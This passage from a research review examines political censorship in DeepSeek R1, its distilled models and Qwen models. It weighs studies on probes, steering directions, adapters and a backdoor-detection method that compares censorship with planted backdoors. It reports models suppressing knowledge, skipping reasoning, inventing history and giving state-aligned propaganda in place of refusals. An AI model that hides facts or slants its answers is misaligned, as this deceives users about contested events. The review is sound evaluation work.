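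Two other results limit how far findings carry over between R1 and other models. Forcing R1 to reason removed most of its censorship, but turning reasoning on made no significant difference to the honesty of the Qwen3 models. Censoring by skipping the chain of thought therefore seems particular to R1, and a remedy that works on R1 may not work on Qwen3. The team also left DeepSeek's 70B distilled model out of the study because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1, a difference they suggest comes from its Llama starting model.

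Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, but using DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made them less truthful. If that holds up, training on text written by DeepSeek can make a model less honest about censored topics even when the text never mentions them. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which backdoors did not pass to student models without examples. These comparisons used only the ten questions set aside for tuning the methods, so the result needs a larger test.

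Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to measure which sentences a model finds more likely. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, wrote 31 true sentences on subjects sensitive in China and paired them with false ones that matched the official line. The margin for each fact is

$$M = \log P(\text{true sentence}) - \max_i \log P(\text{false sentence}_i)$$

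and a positive margin means that the model prefers the truth. Sanchez left the weights of three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, to correct the output of their last layer. After training on 15 of the facts, the adapted models preferred the true sentence for all 15 and, on average, for 11 to 39 percent of the other 16. Sanchez gives 6.5 percent as the rate without the adapter and concludes that the models had the knowledge but suppressed it.

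The numbers do not support that conclusion well. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified 8B model prefers the true sentence for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45 percent. At that rate, it would get about seven of a random 16 facts right without the adapter, but it got only two to four right with it. Either the adapter made the model worse or Sanchez calculated the two baselines differently. These measurements also used pretrained models, so the later alignment training that Sanchez blames cannot have caused the suppression.

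Sanchez also reports that the 8B model passed eight of nine neutrally worded facts but only one of five provocative ones, and interprets this as knowledge that disappears when the wording becomes hostile. But the two groups contain different facts. The neutral fact about Tiananmen is that the government sent soldiers against protesters, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. The margin also adds up log-probabilities over whole sentences without correcting for length. If each extra token lowers the total by 2 units, a true sentence three tokens longer than its rival scores 6 units lower because of its length, about as much as the average margin of −6.2 for the provocative facts. The study tested no version of R1 and adds little to Casademunt and colleagues' case for suppressed knowledge.

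### Whether one direction controls the censorship

If the censorship is superficial, researchers should be able to find it inside the model and change it without affecting much else. They usually look for a direction, which is a pattern in the model's activations that grows stronger or weaker with some behaviour. Strengthening or weakening this pattern while the model runs is called steering, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

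Cyberey and Evans found such a direction in DeepSeek's 7B Qwen distilled model. Their search used the choice between one and two line breaks that decides whether this model reasons. For each prompt they calculated

$$s = P(\text{double line break}) - P(\text{single line break})$$

which runs from −1 (certain to reason) to 1 (certain to skip). They then looked for the direction that best separated high-scoring prompts from low-scoring ones. On new prompts, activations along this direction closely tracked the score, and politically sensitive prompts had the highest values on average, ahead of harmful and harmless ones.

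Steering the model one way along the direction made it more likely to reason, and steering it the other way made it more likely to skip reasoning. This is good evidence that the direction causally affects thought suppression. The evidence about the model's answers is weaker, because Cyberey and Evans show only selected examples. In one, the steered model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject, including government censorship. They did not measure how often steering led to accurate answers, so the study shows that one direction can control whether the model reasons, which is only part of its censorship.

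Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, goes further and argues that models keep the facts along with a separately learned policy for expressing them. The study covers nine open-weight models, including the 7B distilled model, which Frank calls DeepSeek-R1. Frank first warns that a common kind of evidence, the accuracy of probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), can mislead. In every model, probes perfectly separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 others, but they also perfectly separated food from technology and even learned randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and only 48 prompts, a probe can always find some pattern that fits the labels.

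A fairer test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and apply it to a sixth. In the 7B distilled model, the probe was right 93.8 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 50 percent expected from shuffled labels. This suggests that the model represents political sensitivity as a general category. However, the comparison prompts were about non-Chinese subjects, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise Chinese subjects.

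Frank then suppressed the political direction in four models and reports that this made three of them answer accurately. The human ratings show a much smaller change. Of the 32 responses in each condition, pooled across models, the number rated accurate rose from 15 to 17, a gain of 6 ± 24 percentage points, and the number rated evasive fell from 6 to 4. One of the three models was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which had little Chinese political censorship to remove.

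The test cannot show that the political direction is special in the 7B distilled model. The model refused only two of 48 prompts beforehand, and suppressing an irrelevant direction, such as one for formality, could change the refusal rate as much as suppressing the political one.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing questions about Tiananmen but gave invented history instead. It described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor, in 39 percent of 96 responses and gave the wrong date in another 20 percent. Only 1 percent of the responses were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its political direction together with the facts, as the entangled view predicts.

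Another possible explanation is that the intervention was strong enough to damage the model's answers, in which case the invented ones are not evidence about where the facts are stored. Frank's method multiplies the political component of the activations by 1 − α, so α = 1 would remove it exactly. The values used on Qwen3-8B ran from 2 to 20. At α = 8, where the refusals disappeared, the component was seven times its original size with the opposite sign. Casademunt and colleagues recovered many facts from two other Qwen3 models with gentler methods, so the failure of one edit is weak evidence that knowledge and censorship cannot be separated.

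Frank's measurements are more encouraging about whether a model can be decensored without weakening its safety. In the 7B distilled model, the directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.06 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). This fits Microsoft's success in making MAI-DS-R1 answer more political questions while refusing more harmful ones. But unrelated directions can still interact. In Qwen3-8B they were just as unrelated, yet suppressing the safety direction cut the model's refusals of political questions from nearly all responses to 35 percent.

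A method that doesn't start from a list of political prompts gives a different kind of evidence. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a second, presumably clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its reaction to rare triggers, so prompts on which the two still differ may point to hidden behaviour.

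The table shows how many standard deviations each prompt group is above harmless prompts, using two distance measures. A value above about 1.6 would put a group in the top 5 percent.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | By angle | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models with planted backdoors | Various | 7.0 to 205.1 | 4.8 to 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Political censorship | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B (2024) | Political censorship | 0.9 | 1.8 |

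Censorship in Qwen is detectable, but it stands out less than nearly all the planted backdoors. A narrow reaction to certain topics, like a backdoor, should produce a stronger signal, so this somewhat favours the view that the censorship is entangled with the rest of the model. But the method could also explain the weaker signal. For the censorship tests, the clean model came from the same family as the suspect, so any slant both had acquired in pretraining would cancel out. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore claim only to have found an effect of post-training, and say they cannot show whether anyone intended it.

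The DeepSeek result is weak evidence about R1, because DeepSeek-7B is an older, separate model and the study included no reasoning models. But the method would suit the 7B distilled model well. It reads activations at the last token of the prompt, immediately before this model either starts reasoning or skips it, and the distilled model's base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could serve as the clean model. If political prompts produced a spike as sharp as those from backdoors, that would be good evidence that thought suppression is a narrow behavior.

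### What remains when the refusals stop

The strongest evidence that the censorship is entangled with the rest of the model comes from models that hardly refuse at all. Frank had two human raters read the 7B distilled model's Chinese answers to 16 accusatory or provocative questions, two answers per question. They found no refusals and no accurate answers. Of the 32 answers, 25 contained Communist Party propaganda and 11 contained factual errors.

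Distillation may not have caused all of this. Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the same family as the distilled model's starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave propaganda in 30 of 32 answers. The slant may already have been in Qwen, and DeepSeek's samples may have added the refusals and empty chains of thought. If so, undoing only what DeepSeek added would not make the model's Chinese answers accurate. Asking Qwen2.5-Math-7B to complete the same statements would help show whether the slant was there before distillation.

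A developer's newer models can also give slanted answers where its older ones refused. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that read images and text, seven of them Chinese. They used pictures and descriptions of subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and detention camps in Xinjiang, and collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to judge refusal separately from state-aligned framing, meaning an answer that advances the Chinese government's account. In one instance of this framing, a model described a column of tanks as a military parade.

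Four of the models were successive generations of Qwen, with 2,412 responses each:

| Model | Refused (%) | State-aligned framing (%) | Median length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

Refusals roughly halved from the first generation to the last, while slanted answers became almost seven times as common. Longer answers leave more room for a slanted phrase, which may explain some of the rise. But longer answers can't explain the change between the last two generations, when answers became slightly shorter and the share that were slanted rose by nearly 12 points. The models also differ in size and design, so the trend doesn't prove that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with propaganda.

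Frank found a similar pattern in Qwen's text models. Refusals rose from one to four, then fell to none in the two newest models, while average slant rose from 4.33 to 5 on a five-point scale. Frank used only 16 Chinese prompts per model, so the larger study is better evidence for the change.

Yang and colleagues also found that a search for refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the slanted answers. Several of the censorship rates reported for R1's distilled models, including those of Cyberey and Evans, come from such searches and are therefore minimums. None of the nine models Yang and colleagues tested came from DeepSeek, but R1 itself used stock statements far more often than refusals on Naseh and colleagues' questions.

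Measuring slant is harder than counting refusals. Three human experts labelled 200 of the responses, and their agreement on framing was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for refusals. Claude flagged only 44 percent of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, although 86 percent of its flags were correct. Frank's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, erred in the opposite direction, calling 43 of 96 responses evasive when a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. An AI judge can therefore make a model look much better or much worse than it is.

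### Whether any version could be neutral

The no-neutral-core view starts from the premise that slant can come from ordinary training text. Yang and colleagues also found slant in the two models from outside China, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama, which used state-aligned framing in 1.6 percent of their English responses and 6.4 percent of their Chinese ones. Chinese prompts increased this framing in all nine models. Neither Mistral nor Meta had a reason to train its model to follow Beijing's line, so Chinese text on the web is a more likely source than deliberate censorship, as one would expect from Lin's argument. Removing all of DeepSeek's post-training would not remove that source.

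Steering a model to reduce censorship can also change its position. Cyberey and Evans asked the 7B distilled model about Taiwan's independence at different steering strengths. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle. At a moderate strength it reasoned and described the issue as complicated, and at a higher strength it called Taiwan an independent nation. There is no mathematical criterion for which of these settings is uncensored. A developer who chose the moderate strength would be applying a standard of even-handedness, while one who chose the higher strength would be taking a side. This single example can't show that the model's stance always changes so smoothly.

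Current tests would often miss an edit that replaced one government's line with another's, and could count it as a complete success, because they measure slant in only one direction. Frank's scale runs from 1 for neutral, informative answers to 5 for pure party talking points, with no score for an answer that repeats the American government's position or exaggerates China's wrongdoing. Frank reports that all the models scored about 1 on comparable Western subjects, such as the shootings at Kent State University, but a scale for Chinese propaganda would give that result even if the answers favoured the American government. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether an answer favoured the Chinese government's account or was neutral.

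The view that there is no neutral core is weaker where evidence can settle the question, as with the killings around Tiananmen Square, and much of what R1 censors is of this kind. Casademunt and colleagues took their facts from an American model and used another as the checker, but readers can look the facts up elsewhere. The objection that their results merely measure agreement with OpenAI would be reasonable only if independent sources contradicted a good share of those facts.

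A tester could find out whether an edit corrected errors or changed the model's position by scoring each answer from R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 against several fact lists, compiled from Chinese-language sources in Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as from American and European ones. The rating scale would need to measure slant both for and against Beijing. If a modified version scores better than R1 on every list, the edit has corrected errors. If it scores better on one list and worse on another, the edit has changed the model's position, and the developer should say what the new position is.
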